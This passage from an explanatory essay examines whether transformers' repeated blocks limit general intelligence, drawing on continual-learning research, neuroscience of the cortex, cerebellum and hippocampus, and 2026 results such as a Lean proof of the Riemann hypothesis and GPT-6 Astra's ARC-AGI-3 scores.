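| Finding the right one of many similar entries, 16,000 tokens | 61.4 | 8.2 | 14.8 |
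| Extracting facts from documents (FDA) | 67.3 | 37.6 | 41.9 |

Hope does best on the general tests, but the transformer is far ahead on the three retrieval tests in the table. On an easier test, finding a passkey in up to 16,000 tokens, Hope succeeded every time and the transformer succeeded 76% to 89% of the time. A version of Hope that keeps ordinary attention and changes only the feed-forward networks scored within a point of the transformer on both search tasks in the table.

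The tests of continual learning are more relevant here. Behrouz and colleagues converted the feed-forward steps of Llama 3 models into networks that update at different rates, then trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The converted models did better than in-context learning alone at classifying texts when the categories arrived in stages. In another test, models learned to translate Manchu and Kalamang, two languages with very little text online. The model that relied on its context alone did much worse when it learned one language after the other. A model with three extra levels of memory also learned them in sequence, and did almost as well as the context-only model had when it learned each language separately.

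Even so, *Nested Learning* classes test-time training as a form of in-context learning, because the model loses what it learned when the context ends. In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz and colleagues add that Hope only postpones forgetting, since it has to fit new knowledge into the same capacity. They propose periodic "sleep", in which the model activates unused parameters in its slower parts and trains them to reproduce what the faster parts have learned. The model then trains on examples it generates itself.

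A model can also change its weights directly. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, a 27-billion-parameter model edited its own weights and gained 6.6 percentage points on problems it had not seen. The method worked only in the largest model of one family, so the result is early evidence at best.

### How much text a child needs

Needing a lot of data to learn is a separate complaint from having fixed weights. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) reports that children acquire language from fewer than 100 million words, while language models typically need 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Olmo 3 7B was trained on about 6 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token, that is about 45,000 times as many words as a child hears. The comparison is a little unfair in both directions, because the model also learns far more facts than any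 child, while the child can see, act and ask questions.

Under the corrected scaling law, even an infinitely large transformer would predict text poorly after training on 100 million words, about a childhood's worth. For that much text, or about 133 million tokens, the law's data term (the loss due to limited data) is 2.2, compared with 0.08 for Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens. But this estimate extrapolates well below the amounts of text used to fit the law, and it assumes one pass through the data.

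The BabyLM Challenge tests what better methods can do with limited training text. *Call for Papers* (Warstadt, Choshen and colleagues, 2023) set limits of 10 million and 100 million words and invited new architectures, training objectives and ways of ordering the text. The first round drew more than 30 submissions. The winners used LTG-BERT, a modified transformer that learns by filling in hidden words, and outscored models trained on trillions of words in the challenge's tests. Ordering the text from easy to hard, a popular idea, mostly failed.

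*Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that the best model in the second round combined filling in hidden words with predicting the next one. Scores also rose strongly with training compute, even though the amount of text was limited. Both winners were transformers, so repeating one block doesn't prevent a model from learning a lot of grammar from about as many words as a child encounters. However, the winning entries changed several things at once, so the results don't show how much architecture alone contributed.

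Controlled comparisons give a rough idea of how much architecture matters. In the scaling fits for Olmo Hybrid, a transformer needed about 1.8 times as much text as the hybrid. On a logarithmic scale, that is only 6% to 9% of a 1,000- to 10,000-fold gap. An architecture unlike any of these might do much better, but BabyLM results so far give no evidence of one.

### Block, training or deployment?

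A transformer can still take gradient steps after release, and its weights stay fixed mainly because of how companies deploy models. A separate copy of a 27-billion-parameter model takes 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which is a lot to store for each user. Saving only a small set of changes takes less space. Updating one shared copy could leak one user's information to another, and a model that keeps changing may stop behaving as it did in its developer's safety tests.

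Forgetting depends more on the training method than on the type of block. Any network that learns many things in sequence and stores them in shared weights risks forgetting the earlier ones, whether its layers use attention or recurrence. Replacing the blocks would also not fix the part of the problem that Han, Song and Park found in the output matrix.

The block does impose one narrower limit, because its forward pass never changes the weights. A transformer can therefore carry new information only in stored keys and values, which take up more memory as the text grows. Test-time training removes this limit by updating weights as the model reads, and the in-place version does so within the existing feed-forward step. So far, recall has been less reliable when the updated weights have to replace full attention.

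Each test of TTT layers and Titans described here takes place within a single text, so these tests can't show whether saving the weights is worthwhile. To find out, researchers could save a model's memory after each of several hundred working sessions, load it at the start of the next, and compare the model with an identical one that gets written notes instead. The model with notes would probably do better on names and dates, but it is much less certain whether it would also do better on skills that take practice.

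## How the brain's organisation compares

The adult human brain has general intelligence, so its design may show what such intelligence needs. Critics of the transformer point out that the brain's parts are varied. Defenders of the transformer can reply that neuroscientists have long suspected that the neocortex also repeats one circuit. The neocortex is the brain's folded outer sheet, which we use for perception, language and planning.

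### The column and the canonical microcircuit

The neocortex, or cortex, is a few millimetres thick and has six layers of neurons, numbered from the surface down. In the 1950s, Vernon Mountcastle recorded from single neurons in the part of a cat's cortex that handles touch. Neurons above and below one another responded to the same kind of stimulus, but the kind changed abruptly about every 500 micrometres sideways. Mountcastle named these vertical groups columns. *The life of the cortical column* recounts that he later called the column an "elementary unit of organization" of the whole cortex.

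Other researchers found similar units elsewhere, including in the auditory cortex of cats, the whisker area of rodents, the bill area of the platypus, and motor and association cortex (*Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex*). Haueis and Margulies (2026), in *Developing Concepts for Neuroscience*, describe the ambitious version of the idea, in which every column is a separate module that performs the same computation. Areas would then differ mainly because they receive different input, much as the blocks of a transformer share a design but learn different things.

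A more recent candidate for the repeated unit is the canonical microcircuit, a wiring pattern that researchers worked out from neurons in the cat's visual cortex. The thalamus, which relays sensory signals to the cortex, sends weak input to layer 4. Layer 4 passes the signals up to layers 2 and 3, which exchange signals with layer 5. Layer 5 then sends output to layer 6 and to structures below the cortex. Unlike a transformer block, this circuit contains loops, so activity can pass through it several times.

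### Ferrets that saw with their auditory cortex

If cortical areas differ mainly in their input, the auditory cortex should be able to process vision when it gets signals from the eyes. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur tested this in ferrets in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex* (2000). They cut off the normal input to the auditory thalamus at birth, and fibres from the eyes grew into it instead, so the auditory cortex developed with visual input.

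Neurons in the rewired auditory cortex came to respond to edges at particular angles, and were as selective as those in normal visual cortex. In both, neighbouring neurons mostly preferred similar angles, and around certain points the preferred angles were arranged like the spokes of a wheel. But the rewired cortex had only 1.1 of these "pinwheels" per square millimetre, against 4.5 in visual cortex. The sideways wiring had also changed. A tracer injected at one spot labelled about 12 patches of connected neurons in both visual and rewired cortex, but only about 4 in normal auditory cortex. The rewired patches were larger and less regularly spaced than the visual ones. So the input largely determined how single neurons responded, but only partly determined the layout of the map.

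A companion experiment tested whether the animals could use these signals. Researchers trained ferrets with one rewired hemisphere to respond differently to lights and sounds, then showed them lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway covered. The ferrets responded as they did to other lights. They could also tell finer stripes from coarser ones, though their vision was less sharp than through the normal pathway. *Against cortical reorganisation* (Makin and Krakauer, 2023) reports that destroying the rewired auditory cortex eliminated the response to these lights.

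Makin and Krakauer nevertheless deny that the auditory cortex took on a new function. The ferrets never had to judge the angle of an edge, so nobody knows whether the new map of angles was any use to them. The simpler explanation, they argue, is that the auditory cortex applied a generic computation to an unfamiliar input. They use this to argue against the idea that cortex can take on any job, but a generic computation shared by auditory and visual cortex would also support the idea of a repeated circuit, at least for these two areas.

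Both areas are early stages of sensory processing, so the ferret experiments don't show whether the areas used for planning or language share that computation. According to *Connectivity-based structural and functional parcellation of the human cortex using diffusion imaging*, the rewired auditory thalamus also kept its normal cell architecture despite its new input. *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry* describes how the cortex begins as a layered sheet with common features throughout. Gradients of signalling molecules then mark out regions, and neural activity helps to form the finer structures within them.

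### Problems with the column

Haueis and Margulies argue that neuroscientists should stop treating the column as the basic unit of the cortex, because three problems have persisted despite seventy years of improving methods.

Recordings from cortical columns change abruptly every 500 micrometres, but stained tissue shows no boundary there. Mountcastle responded by proposing "minicolumns", about 60 micrometres across, whose neurons connect more strongly up and down than sideways. Later measurements contradicted this by showing that 90% of synapses link to neurons more than 100 micrometres away.

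Many areas also lack columns. The auditory cortex has several maps of sound features, but they often occupy only some of the layers. Closely related animals also differ. Rats and squirrels have neurons that are highly selective for the angle of an edge, but these neurons don't form columns. About 30% of the squirrel monkeys examined had no ocular dominance columns, alternating stripes of neurons that favour the left or right eye. Other squirrel monkeys had them in only part of the visual cortex and could still see normally. Some of the missing columns may exist but have gone undetected, since *A column-like organization for ocular dominance in mouse visual cortex* reports something similar to these stripes in mice.

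The canonical microcircuit avoids the first two problems because it specifies which kinds of neuron connect, without requiring edges or identical responses. It therefore remains plausible that the cortex is uniform in a weaker sense, repeating a wiring pattern rather than a module. It is not yet known whether all mammals share this microcircuit.

### What the cell atlases count

Areas of cortex differ in their layers, too. In the primary visual cortex, layer 4 is thick and has several sublayers, while in the motor cortex the deep output layers dominate. Researchers can also compare areas by measuring which genes are active in each cell and grouping cells with similar patterns. Large whole-brain atlases of this kind date from 2023.

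Yao and colleagues' 2023 atlas of the mouse brain sorts about 4 million cells into 34 classes, 338 subclasses and 5,322 clusters. In the same year, Siletti and colleagues sorted more than 3 million cell nuclei from human brains into 461 clusters and 3,313 subclusters. These numbers depend on how finely the researchers divide the cells, so the higher count for mice doesn't mean mice have more varied brains.

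Most of this variety doesn't come from differences between areas of cortex. Jorstad and colleagues compared eight human cortical areas in 2023 and found the same 24 subclasses of cell in all of them. The proportions of the excitatory neurons varied a lot, and the primary visual cortex had some specialised cells of its own. An artificial equivalent would be a stack of blocks that have the same kinds of part but different widths and numbers of heads. Such a stack would be more varied than a standard transformer, but much less varied than one with a different mechanism for each job.

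Siletti and colleagues found an especially high diversity of cell types in the midbrain and hindbrain, the older structures beneath the cortex. Many neurons there control breathing, posture, hunger and other bodily functions. A count of cell types therefore overstates how many kinds of parts a system would need to reason.

### Most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. Roughly 69 billion are in the cerebellum, at the back of the head, and 16 billion are in the cerebral cortex. The rest of the brain has about 1% of the neurons.

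The cerebellum repeats its circuit far more regularly than the cortex does. Incoming fibres spread their signals over a huge number of tiny granule cells, each of which samples only about four inputs. The granule cells send their output to Purkinje cells, which can each receive more than 100,000 connections. Every Purkinje cell also gets one strong "climbing fibre" from the brainstem. In a theory that dates from around 1970, the climbing fibre reports an error, and the connections that were active at the time change so as to reduce it. If $g_i$ is the activity of granule cell $i$, $w_i$ the strength of its connection, $e$ the error and η the learning rate, then, leaving aside which connections excite and which inhibit,

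$$y=\sum_i w_i\,g_i,\qquad w_i\leftarrow w_i-\eta\,e\,g_i$$

Neuroscientists mostly think the cerebellum uses errors to learn fast predictions and corrections, for movement and probably for some kinds of thought. If a reach for a cup ends too far to the left, for example, an error signal weakens the connections that contributed to the mistake, and the next reach lands closer. This theory doesn't explain everything neuroscientists observe.

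A transformer's feed-forward step has a similar structure, since it expands a vector into a longer one and then takes weighted sums. The cerebellum's learning rule resembles that of a Gated DeltaNet layer, which also updates its memory by multiplying an error by the active input. But the cerebellum keeps what it has learned, while the layer's memory starts afresh with each text.

The brain also repeats one design on an enormous scale. But the number of neurons in a structure is a poor guide to what it contributes. The cerebellum holds 80% of the brain's neurons, yet damage to it mainly disrupts coordination and timing and has milder effects on reasoning.

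### Choosing actions and supplying goals

The basal ganglia, a group of structures beneath the cortex, seem to help select which action or thought goes ahead. Signals run in parallel loops from the cortex through the basal ganglia and thalamus and back to the cortex. In a widely used model, a "Go" pathway lets an action through and a "No-Go" pathway blocks it. The same pathways may control when the frontal cortex keeps or replaces the contents of working memory.

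Dopamine trains the gates. Many dopamine neurons seem to signal the difference between the reward an animal gets and the reward it expected:

$$\delta=r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $V(s)$ and $V(s')$ are the values the animal expects before and after the event, and γ reduces the weight of later rewards. If an animal expects a drop of juice worth 1 and nothing after it, δ is 0 when the juice comes. If the juice doesn't come, δ is −1, and whatever led to the animal's choice becomes less likely.

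Parts of a transformer system do similar work. The learned gates in recurrent layers control what is stored and what fades, and the router in a mixture-of-experts model selects which parts run. Reinforcement learning after pretraining strengthens whatever produced a rewarded answer. None of these is a separate circuit that uses reward to select actions while the model is in use.

In animals, circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem make food, warmth and company rewarding and injury unpleasant, without first having to learn this from experience. In language models, the training loss and the reward for good answers have this role, but developers supply both, and neither has any effect once the weights are fixed. A system that chose its own goals over many years might need an internal source of reward like the one animals have. It is less obvious that a system needs one to solve problems set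 by someone else.

### A model of the hippocampus that contains attention

The closest mathematical link between a transformer and the brain involves the hippocampus, which stores new experiences and recalls them from partial cues. *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation* (Whittington, Warren and Behrens, 2021) compares the transformer with the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, a model of the hippocampus and neighbouring cortex.

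Both models had to predict what an agent would see next as it moved around a grid. For example, the agent sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig, and then west. It has never gone west from the pig, but these four moves form a loop, so the next thing it sees should be the cat. The model has to learn how space works so that it can apply the same rule in a new environment, which it couldn't do by only remembering past sequences.

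The hippocampal model keeps a vector $g_t$ for its current location and updates it after every move $a$:

$$g_{t+1}=\sigma(g_tW_a)$$

where $W_a$ is a learned matrix for that kind of move and σ is a nonlinear function. It also stores each observation $x_\tau$ together with the location $g_\tau$ where it occurred. To predict the next observation, it uses its new location to search this memory. Whittington and colleagues show that, after some simplification, the result is

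$$\hat x_t=\alpha\sum_{\tau<t}(g_t\cdot g_\tau)\,x_\tau$$

with a constant α. This is attention without the softmax. Locations serve as queries and keys, and observations serve as values. After the loop in the example, the current location vector matches the one stored with the cat. If it is perpendicular to the other three, their terms are zero and the model recalls only the cat.

Whittington and colleagues then built a transformer along these lines. Its queries and keys came only from location, its values only from observations, and its position encodings from the update rule above instead of a fixed pattern. With training, some position encodings developed a regular lattice of active spots across space, like the grid cells in a rat's brain. Other units were active in particular places that changed unpredictably between environments, much like hippocampal place cells. The transformer also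 learned from far fewer examples than the original model, although the researchers had not optimised the original and don't claim the comparison was fair.

The result relates two models and doesn't show that the hippocampus is a transformer. The equation holds for a single step of memory retrieval, with no nonlinearity and with two weighting factors assumed constant. It doesn't include the feed-forward steps or the deep stack. Much of the spatial ability comes from the recurrent update of location, which an ordinary transformer doesn't have.

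The equation also does not describe how long a memory lasts. The hippocampus can store an event after one exposure and help keep it for years, whereas a transformer's keys and values last only while the text is in its context.

### Is repeating one block a "structural error"?

In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues that repeating one block for text, images and sound is a "structural error", because the cortex uses different structures for different functions and artificial systems should too. Seol says engineers forgot this because graphics processors run the transformer's large matrix multiplications efficiently. The paper describes the transformer as an artificial hippocampus, good at linking items and recalling sequences, which the field has mistaken for a whole brain.

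#### From anatomy to function

Areas of the cortex do differ in their anatomy. Seol contrasts the primary visual cortex, whose elaborate layer 4 preserves fine spatial detail, with a later area called MT, which combines signals about motion. Seol also accepts that areas share a basic circuit, and quotes a description of the cortex as "themes and variations".

But Seol's opening example shows how risky it is to infer function from structure. In 2017, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simple computer chip with about 3,510 transistors. They disabled transistors and found some that stopped Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders. These looked like "Donkey Kong transistors", but they carried out basic operations that only one of the games happened to need. The researchers knew all of the chip's wiring, yet this had not shown them what it computed. If the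 same is true of brains, we can't tell from thick layers and unusual cells alone which structures an intelligent system needs.

The chip is also a partial counterexample, because it ran very different games on the same hardware. It wasn't uniform, since it had distinct units for arithmetic, storage and decoding instructions, but it didn't need a new kind of unit for each game.

The better evidence here comes from engineering. A convolutional filter that covers 3 × 3 pixels in 64 channels has only 576 weights, however large the image, because it reuses them at every position. In 2012, a convolutional network had an error rate of 15.3% in a major image-recognition contest, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Vision transformers do worse than convolutional networks when trained on mid-sized image collections. This supports the claim that suitable structure reduces the amount of data a network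 needs. It doesn't show that the structure is necessary, since the two designs perform about equally well when trained on billions of images. The 2012 network also ran on graphics processors, so its success came partly from the same hardware that Seol blames for the transformer's dominance.

#### From hardware to clones

The hardware argument is partly right, but the transformer also beat the LSTM when Gundlach and colleagues counted arithmetic operations instead of running time.

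Seol anticipates the objection that mixture-of-experts models provide variety, and replies that they only divide parameters among clones. The experts do usually have the same form and differ only in their weights, but that doesn't mean they do the same job. Han and colleagues found that training gives neurons of one design very different functions, so Seol would need to show that differences in weights don't provide enough variety. Some large models also no longer repeat one block. Kimi K3, for example, uses recurrent layers for about three quarters of its stack.

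#### From attention to the hippocampus

Attention resembles the recall of associated memories, and the equations of Whittington and colleagues support that part of Seol's case. But the comparison leaves out the feed-forward steps, which hold about two-thirds of the parameters in a standard block.

Whittington and colleagues also extend the analogy beyond the hippocampus, suggesting that parts of the cortex may work in a similar way, with grammar taking the place of spatial layout. They point out that people with severe hippocampal damage can still talk and understand speech, and that the internal vectors of transformers predict activity in the brain's language areas. If they are right, the transformer's resemblance to the hippocampus doesn't mean that the transformer is unsuited to language or other cortical work.

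Seol lists several functions that a transformer supposedly lacks:

- **Working memory.** The context window keeps everything, while human working memory selects a few items and protects them from interference. But a model tracking five objects can write down their current order after each swap and then read only the latest one. This is selective updating, done in text.
- **Executive control.** Attention has no separate gate that reward can adjust. That is true of the single mechanism, but a complete system can choose between actions, and reinforcement learning adjusts how it chooses. Whether a dedicated gate would do this better is an experimental question.
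- **Hearing.** Sound has a natural order of frequencies, and the ear is more sensitive to some differences than others. Seol complains that transformers must learn this from data. Yet the paper's main example, the Audio Spectrogram Transformer, receives sound on the mel scale, which spaces frequencies roughly as people hear them. Part of the missing structure is already in the input.
- **Combining the senses.** The brain checks whether a sight and a sound match in time and place before it merges them. Training can teach a network such correlations, but Seol doubts that correlations alone will make it apply these rules reliably. The paper reports no test that would settle this.

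A deeper problem with the claim about scaling is that no measurement of ability could show it to be wrong. Seol describes the limit that larger models will reach as the point at which more scale "no longer answers the architectural question", not the point at which they stop improving. A model could therefore keep getting better at every task and still count as having reached the limit.

Seol's proposed alternative is easier to test. It connects separate modules for vision, hearing, episodic memory, working memory and control, with a transformer as the episodic memory. Seol calls for comparisons with ordinary transformers to see whether the modules reduce the data and compute needed, but presents no results.

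### Necessity or biological constraint

A brain structure may have evolved because intelligence requires it, or because of limits that apply only to animals. Neurons are slow and take energy to run, and the brain doesn't have enough energy for most of them to fire rapidly at once. Long connections take up space, which favours placing neurons that work together close to one another. An animal must also cope soon after birth with very little experience. And evolution has to modify the brain an animal already has, while an engineer can start again with a new design.

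These limits mostly don't apply to a transformer in a data centre. Any block can read what any earlier block added to the residual stream, however far apart they are, and developers can train the model on trillions of words.

To show that a structure is necessary for a function, a study would have to find that the function disappears when the structure is missing. Ocular dominance columns seem unnecessary for normal vision, because the squirrel monkeys with these stripes in only part of their visual cortex could see normally. In the ferrets, cortex that normally handles sound could detect edges, but its map was less orderly and the animals' vision was less sharp. The usual structure in that case seems to improve the function without being essential to it.

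Lesions give stronger evidence about some other systems. People who lose the hippocampus on both sides can no longer form lasting memories of events, and language models with fixed weights have a similar limitation. This suggests that general intelligence needs a way to store new experiences, though the store may not need to resemble a hippocampus or be inside the network.

The same distinction applies to Seol's philosophical argument, which relies on the idea that a mental function can exist in different materials as long as they have the right organisation. That may well be true, but a network's organisation includes its trained weights as well as its layout before training. Some layouts surely make the right organisation easier to learn, but the anatomy of the cortex doesn't show that a repeated block can't learn it. Showing that would require a proof or a long series of failed experiments.

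### Models with unequal parts

In *Brain-Like Processing Pathways Form in Models With Heterogeneous Experts*, Cook, Akarca and colleagues (2025) studied the effects of building variety into artificial networks. They trained small models on 82 tasks of the kind psychologists give to people and animals, such as responding to one signal and ignoring another. Each model had three layers, and in each layer a router divided the work among a recurrent network of 16 neurons, another of 32 neurons, and a shortcut that did no processing.

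By default, the unequal experts didn't form pathways, which are stable groups that handle particular tasks. Across 20 training runs, the amount of computation a model devoted to each task had an average correlation of only 0.03 between runs. The models also depended on experts that seemed unimportant. Blocking every expert that contributed less than 2.5% of a layer's output cut accuracy from 98.2% to 16.4%.

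Cook and colleagues then added a penalty for using larger experts, proportional to the square of their size, so the penalty for the 32-neuron expert was four times that for the 16-neuron one. This raised the correlation between runs to 0.15. Reducing the penalty on tasks the model was still getting wrong raised it to 0.71. Finally, they switched off little-used experts at random during training so that the model learned to work without them. Blocking weak experts now lowered accuracy only from about 86% to between 74% and 78%.

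The models resembled the brain in some ways. Once trained, they used more computation for harder tasks. When the researchers disabled the largest experts, the models could still do easy tasks but failed at hard ones, much like patients with damage to a network in the frontal and parietal lobes. The models also routed difficult tasks to larger experts early in training and gradually shifted them back to smaller ones, similar to how some skills seem to move from the cortex to deeper brain structures with practice.

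These gains came with a drop in accuracy, from 98% to about 86% with all the experts available. The models without the added constraints also had unequal experts, so the experiment tests the effect of the constraints, not whether unequal experts beat equal ones. Two of the three options in each layer were the same kind of network in different sizes, so they would still be clones by Seol's standard.

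There is little evidence that larger brain-inspired models gain much ability from resembling the brain. This was true of the experts trained to follow the brain's networks and of the fast and slow modules in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model.

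## What critics predicted and what transformer systems have done

Several well-known researchers think AI needs a new design, though not necessarily one that resembles a brain. Most heads of the largest laboratories think current methods will lead to general intelligence, perhaps with another idea or two. Both sides have made predictions specific enough to check against results up to December 2026, though fewer of them concern the repeated block than you would expect from the public debate.

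### The critics and their proposals

Yann LeCun, who developed convolutional networks and spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, said in 2023 that language models are an "off-ramp" on the way to human-level AI. At a conference in Paris in July 2026, he called them useful but said they would not lead to real intelligence, as Dina reported in *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (2026). His new company, AMI Labs, is building "world models" meant to understand the physical world as a child or an animal does. It has $1.03 billion in funding, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026).

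Part of LeCun's case is about data. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If the eyes send the brain 2 megabytes per second, the child has received about 10¹⁴ bytes of visual data, roughly as much as 30 trillion tokens of text. LeCun also thinks models should predict a compressed description of what comes next, leaving out unpredictable detail, instead of every word or pixel. But V-JEPA 2, a video model his group at Meta released in 2025 to develop this idea, consists of transformer blocks. LeCun could therefore be right about both the data and the training task even if his world models still repeat one block.

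François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI puzzle tests, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system learns new skills. He has long argued that language models mostly reuse patterns from their training, and that solving new problems requires searching for small programs that explain them. In June 2024 he said that OpenAI "basically set back progress to AGI by five to 10 years" (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*), because laboratories had stopped publishing their research and language models had drawn attention away from everything else.

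Ben Goertzel, who helped to popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", argued in *Generative AI vs. AGI* (2023) that gradual improvements to language models were not a practical route to human-level AI with any realistic amount of computing power. He blamed the models' overall design for weaknesses such as poor multi-step reasoning. He still expected language models to be important parts of a larger system that included other methods.

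Llion Jones, one of the inventors of the transformer, is now chief technology officer of the Japanese company Sakana AI. In a post of 18 September, Sakana AI (2026) wrote that it "would be surprising if there were no more major breakthroughs left". The company complains that current systems state false things confidently, cope badly with new situations and use a lot of energy, while animals learn continuously and from far less data. It accepts that scaling up the transformer might produce AGI anyway, but would still want something more efficient. One of its projects trains networks of up to 1,000 layers without backpropagation, the standard way of computing gradients, though this change in training does not necessarily require different layers.

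Jerry Tworek believed strongly in reinforcement learning at OpenAI, and in 2024 he thought AGI might arrive the following year. He has since founded Core Automation with Rohan Anil, who helped lead pretraining for Google's Gemini models. *离开OpenAI和Google后，两位大模型核心负责人决定卷下一代架构* (2026), 机器之心's account of an interview with both men, sets out their case for a new architecture. Tworek saw test scores rise without a matching rise in reliability outside the laboratory. He concluded that the missing ability is learning after deployment, and he wants to build the learning process into the architecture.

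Anil's complaint is the most relevant to repeated blocks. He thinks a few dozen to about a hundred layers are too few, and that written reasoning is a slow way to make up for the shortage. Still, the two founders don't insist on abandoning the transformer.

### The AAAI survey

Many researchers shared these doubts. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a report by its presidential panel on the future of AI research, which included a survey of 475 respondents, most of them academics. When asked how likely "scaling up current AI approaches" was to produce AGI, 76% answered "unlikely" or "very unlikely".

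The survey question didn't mention architecture, although the result is often cited as a vote against the transformer. Someone who thought transformers only needed a better memory could give the same answer as someone who wanted to replace neural networks. The question was also about scaling alone, which nobody has tested. Since early 2025, developers have enlarged their models while also changing the training methods and surrounding software, so later successes don't show that the 76% were wrong.

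### Those who expect present methods to be enough

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) that "powerful AI" could arrive as early as 2026. He meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, able to prove unsolved theorems and to carry out tasks lasting days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in January 2025 that his company was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". In May 2025 the Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas said that existing algorithms could automate office work if developers collected enough of the right data.

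Demis Hassabis, who founded DeepMind, said in December 2025 that scaling current systems might be enough to reach AGI, but he suspected that one or two more breakthroughs would be needed. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued a month earlier that the years of simple scaling were over and that the field had to return to research, because models generalise much worse than people.

A prediction of "one or two breakthroughs" is nearly impossible to refute unless the breakthroughs are named. Reinforcement learning on written reasoning would probably have counted as a breakthrough before 2024, and looping, which OpenAI seems to have used in GPT-6 Astra, might count now. Tworek makes a more useful prediction by specifying what is missing.

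### Long chains of reasoning

LeCun gave a mathematical reason for his pessimism in talks from 2023. Suppose each token a model writes has a probability $e$ of leaving the set of acceptable answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct})=(1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially with length. He concluded that this was not fixable without a major redesign. Together with Goertzel's remarks on multi-step reasoning, this implies that language models should fail at very long arguments.

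On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, is a claim about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Volunteers verified it within about a day, according to *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean community blog, 2026). They used two independent tools to compare the theorem with the standard statement of the hypothesis, then ran the proof through several separately written checkers.

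If each line had carried an independent one-in-a-million risk of a fatal error, LeCun's formula would give the whole proof about a 1 in 24 million chance of being correct. The formula wrongly assumes that a model can't recover from a mistake. With Lean, a model can find out that a step has failed and try another. Lean is outside the transformer block, and it made this recovery possible without the kind of redesign LeCun had in mind.

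*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of what he and Claude each contributed to the proof. Alpöge had the idea of combining two methods that worked in a simplified setting and found the right place to apply them. After that, he writes, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins with a result that OpenAI announced on 6 October and ends with the proof on 16 November. Because a human expert chose the direction, the proof is weaker evidence that Claude can do independent research than that it can produce long, original arguments.

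Hardly anyone expected an AI-assisted proof of this problem so soon. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 as the date for one. Experienced forecasters had given a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another of the Millennium Prize problems, which include this one, by the end of the year. People who were confident about what these systems can't do have often been wrong, including people with no stake in the argument about architecture.

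Goertzel's prediction is harder to judge. Current systems can do the multi-step reasoning he thought improved language models could not do, but a language model working with a formal proof checker looks rather like the larger system he recommended.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

If language models mainly reuse what they learned in training, as Chollet argues, they should do badly in situations that are new to them. LeCun's view suggests something similar for models trained on text. In January 2022 he said that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn from text that an object on a table moves when you push the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly by the following year. However, a model can easily pick up one example from its training data, especially after a famous researcher has discussed it in public.

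ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, makes that kind of preparation harder. It puts the player in an abstract, turn-based game without explaining the rules or the goal. The player has to explore the game, figure out how it works and plan a way to win. The organisers tested about 500 members of the public, and people could solve every game.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of 3 September 2026, gives Astra a score of 99.9% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%. The comparison is unfair because OpenAI ran Astra with different settings. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains the two test conditions. Under the Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the game, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and compressed long histories to fit the context window. In the table, "effort"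 is the setting for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

A Hacker News commenter, intenex, quotes an estimate, apparently OpenAI's own, that Sol would have scored about 30% with Astra's settings. The fairer comparisons are therefore 62.7% against 7.8%, or 99.9% against roughly 30%, and either is a very large improvement. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) goes too far in its headline, since Sol would apparently still have scored about 70 points lower with the same harness.

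Astra also learned from less experience than people did. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than AI even after AI could solve the games, which makes this one of the clearest failed predictions in this debate.

Sakana's complaint about energy still holds. The organisers estimate that the energy the brain uses in one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for the whole test set. The price of a commercial service covers much more than electricity, but that can't account for most of a gap this large.

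In its notes, Astra invented a shorthand for each game, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record a plan for moving parts of a mechanism. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world, meaning explicit rules and objects that a program can manipulate. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he finds the shorthand "extraordinarily vindicating". He seems to be right that such models help. But Astra wrote its symbols as text while playing, which counts against the further idea that engineers must build symbolic machinery into the network.

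Chollet can claim some support too. His 2019 paper, *On the Measure of Intelligence*, was about adapting to new tasks, and systems improved greatly on his tests once they could do more work on each puzzle. In *ARC Prize 2026*, Faisal (2026) credits this year's progress to symbolic reasoning and adaptation during the test. The best entry in the competition on ARC-AGI-2, the previous version of the test, scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the 2025 winner. The winning programs run offline, so they can't get their answers from a model like Astra.

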